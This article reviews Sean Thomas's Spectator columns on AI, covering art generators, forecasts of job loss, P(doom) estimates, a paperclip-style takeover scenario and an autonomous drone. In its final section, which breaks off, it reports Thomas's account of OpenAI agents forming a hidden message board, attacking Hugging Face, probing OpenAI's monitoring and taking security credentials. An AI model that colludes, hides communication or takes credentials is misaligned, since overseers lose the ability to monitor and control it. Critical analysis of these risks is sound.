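# Sean Thomas's columns on superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity

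## Who Sean Thomas is and what he has written about AI

Sean Thomas (born 1963) is a British journalist, travel writer and novelist. He has written regularly about artificial intelligence since 2022, mostly in The Spectator, a London weekly with American and Australian editions. In several columns he warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or take control of it. In many more he treats the technology as a marvel, an amusement or a threat to jobs.

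Thomas studied at University College London and has also written for The Times, the Daily Mail and The Guardian, mainly on travel, politics and art. He published his best-known books under pseudonyms. As Tom Knox he writes archaeological and religious thrillers, beginning with *The Genesis Secret* (2009). As S. K. Tremayne he writes psychological thrillers, including *The Ice Twins* (2015), which reached number one among paperback novels in Britain. In a 2025 column about his work, Thomas wrote that a thriller plot has to steer "a fine line between entertainment and believability". He uses the same skill in his journalism, so readers have to separate how vividly he describes a danger from the reasons he gives for it.

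Nothing in Thomas's published biography suggests that he trained in computer science. He knows AI from using it, following the news and talking to acquaintances, some of whom appear in his columns under false names. A senior barrister he called "James" met him in a Soho club in December 2025 and supplied the material for *AI will kill all the lawyers*. In 2026 "Liam", a businessman who once played chess at the highest level, did the same for a column on teams of humans and computers. Outsiders cannot check these sources. When Thomas writes about extinction, he relies more on named people inside the AI companies, whose statements are on record.

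He also has a stake in the matter, since he makes his living by writing and expects machines to take over that work. In January 2023 he announced the end of writing. In 2026 he recalled that fellow writers had scorned him and that technical people had told him a "mere hack" could know nothing about AI. His position may make him quick to see a threat, but he has the experience to judge whether a chatbot writes well.

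### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In a 2024 column, Thomas described it as "machines as smart as the best of us", which is a slightly higher standard. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task.

An existential threat is a danger that could kill all humans or permanently end their control of their own future. This is narrower than everyday use suggests, since it excludes a disaster that killed millions but left the survivors free to rebuild. Permanent rule by machines would count even if everyone survived. P(doom), a half-joking term that borrows the notation of probability theory, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Because it is a personal judgement, two people with the same information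 can give very different figures.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems.

### The columns from 2022 to 2026

Thomas published at least 29 columns on AI in The Spectator between April 2022 and November 2026. He wrote at least two in 2022, two between January 2023 and the first days of 2024, ten in the rest of 2024, seven in 2025, and eight in 2026 by November. The figure for 2023 is probably well short of the true number. By the spring of 2024, Thomas was already remarking that he wrote about AI "a lot", and that readers kept replying with a yawn and asking him to wake them when it did something.

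Thomas still writes mostly about other subjects. Even between the summer and November of 2026, when he was most alarmed about AI, only five of his roughly twenty pieces dealt with it. The others covered subjects such as the decline of French in Morocco, a heatwave on the French Atlantic coast and the case for smarter shopfronts in London. He now seems to write about AI at least partly for Americans. The magazine's American site labels articles that come from the British edition, and every AI column it lists from 2022 to the middle of 2024 has that label, but only one of the eight from 2026 does.

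Thomas identifies human survival as his subject in the headline or opening paragraphs of only five of the 29 columns. *Are we ready for P(doom)?* appeared in early 2024, and the other four appeared in 2026. *Where will AI strike first?*, published that spring, begins with the human habit of expecting the apocalypse. Later in the year he published *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind*, then *Can we just stop AI?*, then a column on Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had just called on his industry to slow down.

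Ten columns concern what AI will do to a particular trade or art. Thomas began with painters and illustrators and later covered writers, musicians, editors, podcasters, lawyers and antiques dealers. He had OpenAI's GPT-5 model write part of the antiques column to show that machine writing need not be "slop".

The remaining fourteen are hard to sum up. In 2025 Thomas flew to Naples to test whether earphones could translate spoken Italian as he listened. He also praised driverless taxis and considered what flirtatious chatbots might do to marriage. Earlier that year he had argued that all AI is censored, not just the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and had complained of "midwit machines" that destroy thinking. Around the turn of 2024, he wondered whether people would come to worship AI. Two years later he returned to the subject of religion in a Spectator podcast about Moltbook, a social network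 for AI programs that had apparently devised a faith.

Thomas has spent much of his time on AI enjoying it, which makes his alarm harder to attribute to a fixed belief in catastrophe or a general dislike of machines. But a weekly magazine rewards strong reactions of either kind, and his headlines tend to contain superlatives whether the news is good or bad.

### Machine-made pictures, 2022

Thomas wrote a novel about a sinister machine before he reported on a real one. In *The Assistant* (2019), which he wrote as Tremayne, a newly divorced woman called Jo lives in a high-tech flat in Camden, the part of London where Thomas lives. A talking home assistant named Electra runs the heating and the lights, and late one night it tells her, "I know what you did." A reviewer for the Pakistani newspaper Dawn picked out the possibility that the controller may soon become the controlled. The danger in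 the novel, however, is the surveillance and blackmail of one woman rather than human extinction.

His first two columns on AI were about art. In *Can you tell which of these artworks was created by a computer?*, published in April 2022, Thomas (2022) showed readers four abstract pictures that all appeared to be by the Russian painter Wassily Kandinsky, and challenged them to spot the ones made by a computer. He revealed in the last lines that the upper left picture came from a program called Elbo AI and the lower left from Dall-e 2, OpenAI's new image generator. The Spectator's *Art attack* (2022) is the same column under its Australian headline.

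Between posing the puzzle and answering it, Thomas explained where such programs came from. OpenAI had released three language models, GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, which continue a text by predicting what comes next. They grew from 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 1.5 billion and then 175 billion. Thomas compared a parameter to a synapse, a connection between brain cells, and said a human brain has about a quadrillion of them. By that loose comparison, GPT-3 had less than a five-thousandth of a brain's connections, yet it wrote jokes that made him laugh, which he found "deeply unsettling".

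Thomas called GPT-3 a "galaxy-sized autocomplete machine" and reported that most experts said it had no intelligence. He also gave the counterargument that all intelligence may be a form of autocomplete, in which case GPT-3 already had some. He did not choose between the two views.

One part of this history is misleading. Thomas wrote that someone tried asking GPT-3 for an illustration of a baby radish in a tutu walking a dog, and that the model produced it, baffling its own programmers. But OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-3 on captioned pictures so that it would draw from descriptions. The range of its drawings may have surprised people, but the ability to draw was intended. This matters because a machine is more worrying if it picks up skills its makers never intended.

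Dall-e 2 used another method, called diffusion. The program starts from random pixels and, guided by the words of the request, removes the randomness step by step until a picture remains. Thomas reproduced one result, a raccoon in a space helmet with the cosmos reflected in the glass, and admitted he was in awe. He wrote in The Spectator that Dall-e 2 was "possibly going to destroy many of the commercial art jobs in the world", meaning the work of illustrators, cartoonists, graphic designers and makers of book covers. He advised parents not to send their children to art college. He thought fine artists would survive, because buyers will always want prestigious works by famous humans. He also expected trouble for auction houses once such programs, already so good at forgery, could make physical objects with 3D printers.

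Thomas had tried the Kandinsky puzzle on "quite a few people", and about four in ten got it right. He concluded that computers had passed a kind of artistic Turing test. In the original test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its answers from a person's. The four-in-ten figure does not support Thomas's conclusion. There are six ways to pick two pictures out of four, so someone who knew that two were fake and guessed would be right about 17 per cent of the time. Someone who did not know the number of fakes would do worse. If a right answer meant naming both fakes, the people he asked did more than twice as well as chance, so some of them could see a difference.

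Thomas did not report how many people he asked or exactly what he asked them, so the result is weak evidence either way. The test also favoured the AI. Thomas himself noted that OpenAI had deliberately made Dall-e 2 bad at human faces and bodies, to prevent faked pictures of real people, and that it was better at abstracts. Still, most of his respondents failed to pick out the pictures made by programs that were only weeks or months old.

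Thomas's second column, *I've seen the future of AI art*, followed a few months later, about a week after the British company Stability AI released a rival generator, Stable Diffusion. He reported that Dall-e 2 had "already been overtaken". He was most struck that Stability AI let anyone use the program from the start. People could generate pictures slowly for free or quickly for about a penny each, with some limits on sexual and prejudicial images.

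His first experiments failed. He wanted a newspaper-style illustration of a panda on a psychiatrist's couch, but after half an hour his best result was a pensive fox staring at a bearded old man with three legs. He compared himself to someone using an early jet to go shopping. So he stopped giving exact orders and began to treat the program as a gifted, drunken collaborator in making something frightening. He asked for imitation old photographs, because he finds photographs naturally creepy. The results were eerie but not scary. Then he added "albino" to his requests and got dozens of pictures that he thought horrible, including one of a screaming child that still made him flinch.

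The full headline called the future of AI art "terrifying", but Thomas is a thriller writer who loves horror films, and he spent hours trying to frighten himself. The program could produce frightening pictures on request, but it showed no purpose of its own, and Thomas acknowledged that it needed a human to sharpen the requests. He attributed the effect of the word "albino" to its sad associations with fear, loneliness and illness. If he was right, the program had presumably learned those associations from pictures and captions that people had made.

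Thomas feared for art. He wrote that the moment "feels like a singularity", a word that writers on AI usually use for the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. He used it for a transformation of creativity that he expected to reach film, animation and sound soon, and he found this as exciting as it was scary. The pace of change had also begun to impress him, because his account of the leading image generator had gone out of date within months.

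Thomas does not discuss human survival in either column. By 2026 he was making three main claims about it. The first is that AI is advancing very fast, faster than the public has noticed. He likened the mood in London to that of February 2020, the last ordinary weeks before the pandemic. The second is that such AI could destroy humanity or rule it. The third is that people may be unable to stop it, since even researchers who believe their work could kill everyone carry on.

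## How fast he expects AI to advance, and how his forecasts have fared

Thomas expects AI to take over most skilled mental work within years, and he thinks machines that match the human mind may arrive just as soon. He bases this on product launches, his own trials of the tools, and hints from people who work in the industry or claim to. He rarely gives dates of his own. Most of the deadlines in his columns come from other people, and his boldest forecast, that AI will end human writing, has no deadline. It is therefore easier to judge whether he was right about the direction of events than about their speed.

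### Artificial general intelligence

Thomas made his first forecast about general intelligence in *How Australian rock art warns us about 2023*, which The Spectator published on 10 December 2022. He described the "contact art" of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Aboriginal painters recorded the first Europeans they met. One painted rifleman holds his weapon like a spear, and one horse looks like a kangaroo. Thomas thought people were about to be just as confused when they met AI. According to rumours, OpenAI would release GPT-4 in early 2023 with 100 trillion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-3. He wrote that such a model might appear "entirely and flawlessly intelligent to everyone".

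GPT-4 did come out in March 2023, though OpenAI never confirmed the parameter count. It did not seem flawless to everyone, and by November Thomas himself described AGI as still to come. He had also hedged in December by saying AGI would arrive "next year or next decade", which covers almost any date into the 2030s.

He still claimed success. In *It's time to make friends with AI* (2023), written about four weeks after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, he told readers "I told you so". He recalled predicting that 2023 might bring humanity's first non-human intellect, or something so close that any caveats would seem trivial. The original column was less definite. His evidence was the chatbot's apparent personality. It had told one user that it thought it was sentient but could not prove it, and had declared love to a New York Times journalist. But Thomas also reported that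 it invented facts and insisted on its errors.

*Rishi Sunak is too late* (2023), published in November as the British prime minister hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, opens by relying on "Jimmy Apples", an anonymous account on the social network X. The person behind it hinted that they worked at OpenAI, gave GPT-4's launch date ten days in advance and knew the company's internal code names. They also predicted AGI by 2025, then said in September 2023 that OpenAI had already achieved it "internally". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated the phrase on Reddit and later said he was joking.

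A correct launch date suggests that Jimmy Apples knew OpenAI's schedule, but someone with no technical expertise could know that. It does not show that Jimmy Apples could recognise AGI or had seen any. The 2025 deadline has passed, and by Thomas's own standard Jimmy Apples was wrong. Thomas defined AGI in that column as a computer that can do virtually any task as well as a human, and in May 2026 he still thought AI needed a talented person's help to write well.

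Thomas acknowledged that the account might be fake. He was more confident that industry leaders expected AGI within two to ten years, with 2027 or 2028 a popular guess. Those years have not arrived yet, but progress since 2023 has made the guess look more plausible.

### The launches of February 2024

In *AI just exploded. Again*, Thomas turned to product launches, such as Google's announcement on 15 February 2024 of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that could take in very long documents. Google's researchers gave it the 402-page transcript of the Apollo 11 mission and asked for three funny moments, which it found in 30 seconds. When they showed it a crude drawing of a boot, it picked out the passage where Neil Armstrong steps onto the moon.

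About 90 minutes after Google's announcement, OpenAI revealed Sora, which makes videos of up to a minute from written descriptions. Two days earlier Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had said that nobody knew how to do this properly. This is good evidence that a leading expert can underestimate the pace of AI, though people who seem well informed can also overestimate it, as Jimmy Apples did.

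Fortune (2024) reported that many journalists and technologists had criticised Google over a December 2023 video, which Google had edited so that Gemini seemed faster and better at understanding live scenes than it was. Thomas does not mention this, but he tested Gemini 1.5 Pro himself in spring 2024. It handled a whole novel, which supported Google's claim about long documents.

Thomas also wrote that AI was improving exponentially, like grains that double on each square of a chessboard. He compared Sora's polished scenes with a clip, made less than a year earlier, in which the actor Will Smith's face fell apart as he ate spaghetti. The two examples show clear improvement, but they cannot show steady doubling, because two points also fit a straight line.

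Thomas took his deadlines for job losses from other people. The director James Hawes expected television shows made entirely by AI in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. According to Thomas, the former Disney executive Jeffrey Katzenberg predicted that 90 per cent of animation jobs would go in three years, which means early 2027 if counted from the column's date. The closest Thomas came to citing an actual effect was the film-maker Tyler Perry's decision to halt an $800 million studio project after seeing what Sora could do. That decision shows how much a demonstration can frighten an investor, but Sora had not yet replaced anyone at the studio.

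### Musicians and editors

For *Now AI is coming for musicians* (March 2024), Thomas tried Suno, a program that sets lyrics to music in any style the user requests. He gave it lines from a Spectator article about a politician and asked for bluegrass, then for something like a Vivaldi aria. Suno garbled some words and dropped others, but a rock ballad it made from an activist's tweet had a chorus that stayed in his head for about an hour.

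Thomas saw no obvious reason why Suno would not make superb music "in three or six years" (2027 to 2030). He thought live performance would probably be the only work left for humans. He reasoned that image generators had been just as clumsy 18 months earlier and had improved fast. That trend supports his forecast better than one catchy chorus does, but "superb" has no agreed measure and the earliest date is still ahead. Even superb recordings would not determine whether music teachers, or composers whom film directors like to have in the room, keep their work.

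His trial of an AI editor was more informative. In *The person who edited this will soon be redundant*, from spring 2024, he gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the draft of his novel *The Hurler's Girl*. Within 20 seconds it listed flaws including too many red herrings, too much coincidence and two thin characters. Thomas felt as if someone had slapped him. His human editor had already made much the same criticisms, "down to minor details", and Thomas thought Gemini's version was slightly sharper.

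That comparison gives the trial some weight, although Thomas did not print the editor's notes, so readers cannot check whether they matched Gemini's. Many of Gemini's complaints could apply to almost any thriller. Its feedback also included a complaint that the cause of a character's death was ambiguous, followed by praise for the ambiguous ending for giving the reader much to think about.

Thomas predicted that AI would devastate traditional publishing within five years, by 2029. More than two years into that period, a program can write a manuscript report very well, but editors also choose which books to buy, and people still make those choices. In April 2026 the New Statesman (2026) described an industry where most authors still had to get past human agents before a publisher's editor would see their work. Two agents had noticed more submissions written by AI, and one said he saw no point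 in representing them.

### Lawyers

Thomas took his forecast for the legal profession from "James", the anonymous barrister he met in Soho. In *AI will kill all the lawyers*, James described removing the identifying details from a real civil appeal that had taken him a day and a half to write. He and his colleagues then gave the case to Grok Heavy, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. After some prompting, it took 30 seconds to produce a document he considered much better than his own. He concluded that law was finished for almost everyone, and warned his niece against training for a job that would not exist "in ten years. Or less".

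James is well placed to judge a legal document, and he was praising a rival's work over his own. Still, this was one case, an expert had guided the program, and James knew which version it had written. Thomas does not report whether anyone checked the citations, which matters because chatbots sometimes invent them. James dismissed such errors as "temporary bugs". The barrister David O'Mahony writes in *AI in law* that a senior judge had issued a "wake-up call" to the profession in June 2025 over lawyers' misuse of AI.

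*AI will not kill all the lawyers*, a reply to Thomas in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, objects that a machine cannot accept responsibility for its advice. Better software may fix the errors, but it would not answer this objection. Yet if one lawyer can take responsibility for work that once occupied ten, the profession could survive while most of its jobs disappeared.

AI may also create legal work. The Law Gazette gives the example of a proposed American rule on cryptocurrency. Officials expected about 200 public comments, but campaigners built an AI app to write them, and more than 120,000 arrived. The same could happen with complaints and legal claims, though recipients can use AI to read them.

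The Master of the Rolls, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, took the opposite view from James in a 2026 speech, *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*. He said people who think society will not need lawyers are wrong, but he took this as a premise. James's deadline is the end of 2035. The number of trainee places barristers' chambers offer over the next few years will be better evidence than how confident either man is.

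### Writers

Thomas made his most sweeping forecast in *AI is the end of writing*, in January 2023. He argued that all writing follows algorithms, or sets of rules for solving problems, and that computers are good at algorithms. ChatGPT could already write a comic rhyme that turned Meghan Markle into a cat. The Victorian poet Gerard Manley Hopkins also followed rules, including those of *cynghanedd*, a Welsh system of repeated consonants and stresses, so Thomas saw no reason why a later program could not equal Hopkins.

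Thomas's argument uses the word "algorithm" too loosely. Someone could write down the rules of *cynghanedd*, but he also lists "make new comparisons" among Hopkins's rules, which names a goal without explaining how to reach it. His conclusion may still be right, because programs such as ChatGPT pick up patterns from examples and do not need the rules spelled out.

Thomas predicted the order in which writers would lose their work. Academic essays, fan fiction and self-published novels would go first, followed by routine journalism, copywriting and legal drafting. Serious journalism, genre fiction, biography and screenplays would come next. Finally, a computer would write something like James Joyce's *Ulysses*, "only better". He thought memoirs and travel books might survive, because computers cannot go to war or drink mojitos in the Maldives. He gave no dates, but he called fan fiction "instantly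 doomed", and people are still writing it nearly four years later.

An early test came that May, when American screenwriters went on strike. They wanted studios to stop using AI to write or rewrite scripts, and the studios offered an annual consultation. In *Writers are doomed to fail in their war against AI* (2023), Thomas sympathised with the writers but argued that no sane studio could accept their terms, because foreign competitors would gain an advantage by using AI. He expected such battles "mainly to be lost, and likewise the entire war", though he didn't say when the war would be lost. According to Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting*, the strike lasted 148 days and ended with the first rules on AI in any creative industry's collective agreement. The writers had won limits on the technology, so Thomas was wrong about the strike.

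In *Is the end of writing finally upon us?* (May 2026), Thomas said he stood by "every word" of his 2023 forecast and that events were moving faster than he had predicted. The forecast gave no dates, so readers can't check whether they are. He was responding to readers' accusations that AI had written a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Thomas called AI detectors highly unreliable and put more weight on the story's prose, in which a woman's walk "made benches become men".

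The detector evidence is stronger than Thomas suggested. The writer Ian Leslie reports that a detector run on every winning story since 2012 flagged one from 2025, three from 2026, and none from earlier years. A tool that made mistakes at random would probably have flagged some older stories too. James O'Sullivan, in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, considers it settled that AI can write such fiction.

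Thomas said "I told you so" again that September, in *Did AI write the French book of the year?* (2026). Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer living in Quebec, had sold nearly 35,000 copies in France of a novel about a schoolteacher who flees Haiti's gangs. An anonymous account on X then ran parts of the novel through the AI detector Pangram and announced that AI had written almost all of it. Orélien denied using AI, and his French publisher defended him. Thomas accepted that nobody should be convicted on Pangram's result alone. He added that a blogger had run 20 of Orélien's texts from 2010 to 2017 through Pangram, which rated 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI. This weakens the theory that the detector was just reacting to Orélien's creolised French.

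Two days after the column, the Goncourt Academy dropped the novel from contention for France's leading literary prize, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orélien called the campaign racist and promised a file proving he wrote the book. He had given up on proving it by mid-October, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. Diane de Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, argues that the accusation served a political project. Neither the accusers' motives nor Orélien's failure to prove that AI didn't write the book settles who did.

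Thomas's forecasts gained firmer support in November, when Euronews reported in *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026) that the Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada had admitted using AI in his book to "play with" the reader. This fits a stage Thomas had described in May, when he compared literature to "centaur chess", in which a strong player with a computer beat any human or computer alone. Thomas expects the partnership to end, as it did in chess, once the machine no longer gains from human help.

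The evidence on writers' livelihoods is more mixed. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, about half of the British novelists questioned expected AI to replace their work entirely, and 39 per cent said it had already reduced their income, though that figure relies on their own judgment of the cause. The novelist Lionel Shriver blames her trade's decline more on a shrinking readership than on AI.

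Better machine writing also does not necessarily put human writers out of work. James Machell, who works for a science fiction magazine, writes in *AI isn't killing literature* that AI writes better than most people but that its stories do not get past the slush pile, the heap of unsolicited submissions. The prize scandals suggest that some machine prose now gets further. A writer for The Booker Prizes expects AI novels as compelling as human ones, perhaps by 2030, but doubts that human novelists will disappear. Thomas was right that machine writing would improve far beyond what his critics expected, but he has not shown that people will stop paying human writers.

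### Does AI only predict the next word?

Thomas's technical critics told him in 2023 that AI was "just a glorified next-word-predictor". This roughly describes how a chatbot produces text. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Readers cannot tell from the description how much the model can do, because some words are very hard to predict. A program that correctly completes "4,817 times 362 equals" for numbers it has never seen must have some way of multiplying. One that names the faults a professional editor found in an unpublished novel must have learned something about plots.

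*AI will never write good fiction* (2025), published in Thomas's own magazine, makes an artistic version of the objection. It describes a nineteenth-century machine that composed Latin verse with correct words and metre but no artistry, and argues that chatbots do the same on a larger scale. If so, experienced judges ought to notice the lack of artistry, and the Commonwealth judges may not have. Thomas had answered a similar complaint during the screenwriters' strike, writing that Joyce also learned by reading other people's books, and that a cheetah runs on four legs but still runs faster than a man. This shows that an unfamiliar method can produce good results, but not that AI's results will be better than ours.

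In his column on editors, Thomas made the opposite mistake and claimed too much for AI. He quoted a Reddit user who said Gemini had identified what a passage of extended metaphor described and explained how it knew. From this and his own experience, Thomas suggested that there was evidence, if not proof, that Gemini was reasoning or even becoming conscious. One user's story is weak evidence of reasoning, and a program might reason without being conscious. His forecasts about jobs don't depend on either claim, since a publisher who wants a cheap manuscript report can use AI without knowing whether it reasons or is conscious.

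### From speed to danger

During the 2024 British election, Thomas's *AI will change everything* compared AI to a war that everyone knew was coming "in the next few years" and that might even endanger humanity. The comparison combines a claim about how soon AI will arrive with a claim about what it will do. If he is right about the pace, people will have little time to prepare for powerful AI. But a machine could write better than Joyce and argue better than James while doing only what its users asked. To predict a catastrophe, Thomas also needs reasons to think that such a machine would act against people, or help some of them attack the rest, and that nobody could stop it.

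In his early columns, Thomas relies on an analogy for this step. He ends the rock art column by describing how European settlement drove most of the Aboriginal people from their homelands, and offers this as a glimpse of humanity's "ultimate fate". But the settlers wanted land, and Thomas does not explain why AI would want anything. About three months later, believing that the encounter with AI had begun, he recommended greeting it as a "brand new friend" and hoped it would relieve loneliness. In both columns he thought AI was advancing fast, so speed alone cannot explain why the first was gloomy.

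## Why he thinks AI could destroy or rule humanity

By February 2024 Thomas had stopped relying on the comparison with European settlers. In *Are we ready for P(doom)?* he quoted estimates, mostly from people who work on AI, of the chance that it ends in catastrophe. He came back to the danger in 2026 with *Where will AI strike first?* (2026) and then with *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), which The Spectator Australia carried on 4 September. He never sets his argument out in order, but the three columns together contain four premises:

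1. AI will soon match human intelligence, then improve itself until it far exceeds it.
2. A machine that much more capable than people could kill them all or rule them.
3. There is a serious chance that it would.
4. People will probably not stop anyone from building it.

Thomas mostly assumes that a superintelligent machine would have the power to destroy people. This is plausible, since humans dominate stronger animals by being cleverer, although a machine would also need some way to act on the physical world. The claim that it would use this power needs more support, and for that he relies on the experts.

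### The experts' estimates

Thomas copied 18 estimates of P(doom) from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Yann LeCun of Meta gave the lowest, less than 0.01 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the highest, more than 99 per cent. The mean in a 2021 survey of 44 AI safety researchers was 30 per cent. Thomas called the people on the list "true experts in the AI field", but they include Lina Khan, a lawyer who then ran the US Federal Trade Commission, and a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. PauseAI also has a reason to collect alarming figures, and many people go into AI safety because they are already worried about AI.

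The estimates are also hard to compare. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 per cent was for human extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave 10 to 20 per cent, and up to 50 per cent if AI reaches human level. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave 10 to 90 per cent, a range too wide to be very informative. Thomas acknowledged that some people on the list meant enslavement and others extinction. He discounted LeCun's figure because LeCun had just been wrong about AI-generated video, but that mistake was about the pace of progress and is weak evidence about whether a capable machine would turn on people.

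In 2026 he used a better source, a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the mean estimate of the risk was 14.4 per cent and the median 5 per cent. The research group AI Impacts had selected people because they published at leading conferences, not because they worried about AI. In The Spectator Australia, Thomas presented the median as a one in twenty chance of "losing all humanity very soon", but the survey question covered the next 100 years and counted permanent and severe loss of human power as well as extinction.

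Thomas cites Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, in the first and last of the three columns, and Yudkowsky in the first two. He gives a number from each man but not the reasoning behind it. He reports Hinton fairly, writing in 2026 that Hinton had used figures of 10 and 20 per cent and hinted that the truth may be higher. In 2024 Hinton had said his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and explained that he gives a lower figure to allow for colleagues who disagree. Hinton has since suggested building AI that cares about people much as a mother cares about her baby.

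Yudkowsky's 99 per cent conveys how certain he is, but it is misleading without its condition, which is that someone builds superintelligence. He and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they believe governments could still prevent anyone from building it. The Spectator reported in a feature on Soares that the pair want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence.

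### Why a machine would harm people

In the 2024 column, Thomas imagined "impatient computers" turning the world into a pile of paperclips. He was alluding to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes more metal and energy to make more paperclips, and it kills everyone, without any ill will, because people might switch it off before it can make more. Thomas leaves out this reasoning, and by calling the computers "impatient" he gives them a human motive that isn't part of the thought experiment.

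The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to this kind of fear in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), years before Thomas wrote about it. He argued that people who expect clever machines to seize power confuse intelligence with motivation, since a machine can be good at solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone. This is a good answer to the fear of impatient computers, but it works less well against the paperclip machine, which has no wish to dominate and does its damage while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

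Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on this second kind of harm. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* breaks their case into premises, one of which is that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys people as a side effect. The magazine also identifies an unstated assumption, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The assumption matters because such a machine would have little reason to resist its owners. Whether one can be built may not matter in practice, however, because companies already sell agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and an agent is useful because it pursues a goal.

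Thomas makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do, one that requires only a serious chance of disaster. He could accept that their argument has gaps and still be alarmed, but he would have to tell readers what the argument is.

### His routes to disaster

The three columns contain at least ten ways in which AI might do harm.

| Route | What the AI does | Why | What Thomas offers |
|---|---|---|---|
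| Market crash | Trading programs all sell at once | They learned from the same data and misread the same headline | A mechanism |
| Driverless cars | Hundreds of cars crash in different cities | One software update gives them all the same fault | A mechanism |
| Deepfake war | Produces a fake video of a leader declaring war | Somebody wants a hoax, and armies react before anyone checks it | A mechanism |
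| Engineered virus | Designs and runs laboratory experiments | People cannot resist the temptation to make new viruses | Part of a mechanism |
| Collapse of film, television and games | Makes a film for a few hundred dollars | Studios cannot match the price | A mechanism |
| Machine-made nuclear war | Starts the war | He gives no reason | An image |
| Extermination | Turns the world into paperclips or ash | The computers are "impatient" | An image |
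| Captivity | Keeps people like cattle or zoo animals | He gives no reason | An image |
| Autonomous weapons | A drone picks its final target | Its makers programmed it to | A real case |
| Rogue agents | Programs band together to attack a company | He gives no reason | A real case |

Thomas explains how a disaster would happen only in the scenarios that most of humanity survives, not in those where everyone dies or ends up in a zoo. The engineered virus comes closest to an explained disaster that kills everyone, but he does not say who would release it, and his precedent for it is the Covid pandemic. His precedent for the market crash is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon.

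Thomas considers the collapse of the entertainment industry the most likely first sign of trouble, "near-certain" and probably due before 2030. He had seen three minutes of convincing disaster-movie footage that the makers of Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video generator, produced in a day for a few dollars. If he is right, millions of people, including film crews, could lose their jobs, and he expects a wider economic collapse to follow. Although his column opens with the comet that wiped out the dinosaurs, people would survive this collapse and still govern themselves.

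### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Thomas opened his September column in The Spectator Australia with an account of a Russian drone attack in July. Human operators sent the small drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, he wrote, and its onboard Nvidia chip chose the final target, "apparently propane tanks". The explosion killed three civilians.

He took the story from The New York Times, which had interviewed Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site, summarised their evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator to steer them. The one that killed the three people flew on 6 July in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was unencrypted,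 so they could see the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code for the kinds of object it was trained to attack. They believe an operator chooses a place such as a petrol station beforehand, and the drone looks for something like a propane tank when it arrives.

Thomas's opening summary matches these findings, but he leaves out how the three people died. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and blew up before it reached the tanks. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* similarly reports that it hit a wall. So Thomas goes too far when he writes of a machine that chooses "when, and who, to kill", and later of a drone that "picks its own victims". People chose the time and place, and the software then chose some tanks as its target and missed them. Nothing in these accounts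 suggests that it singled out a person.

Some doubt remains about the rest. Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Russia has not acknowledged the incident. The New York Times photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could have steered a drone with no antenna. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

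The drone is weak evidence about superintelligence. A cheap computer that recognises propane tanks is far less intelligent than a person. It also had no aims that conflicted with its makers' aims, its failure was technical, and the danger came from the people who launched it.

The case weakens the common reassurance that humans will always make the final decision to kill. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, written before the attack, the Washington research institute CSIS called human oversight "critical in engagement decisions". Russia has apparently given up that oversight in Zaporizhzhia, and Meduza reports that a former Ukrainian defence minister says Ukraine is testing similar systems in Crimea. An AI that turned against people would be more dangerous if many weapons could fire without human approval.

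### OpenAI's agents

Thomas described a more relevant case in one paragraph of the same column. By his account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company meant to keep apart, found software they all shared and turned it into a secret message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some volunteered for what they called "permadeath" so that the others could learn how OpenAI was watching them. A more capable model later found the abandoned board and used it to obtain the credentials for the company's security monitoring.

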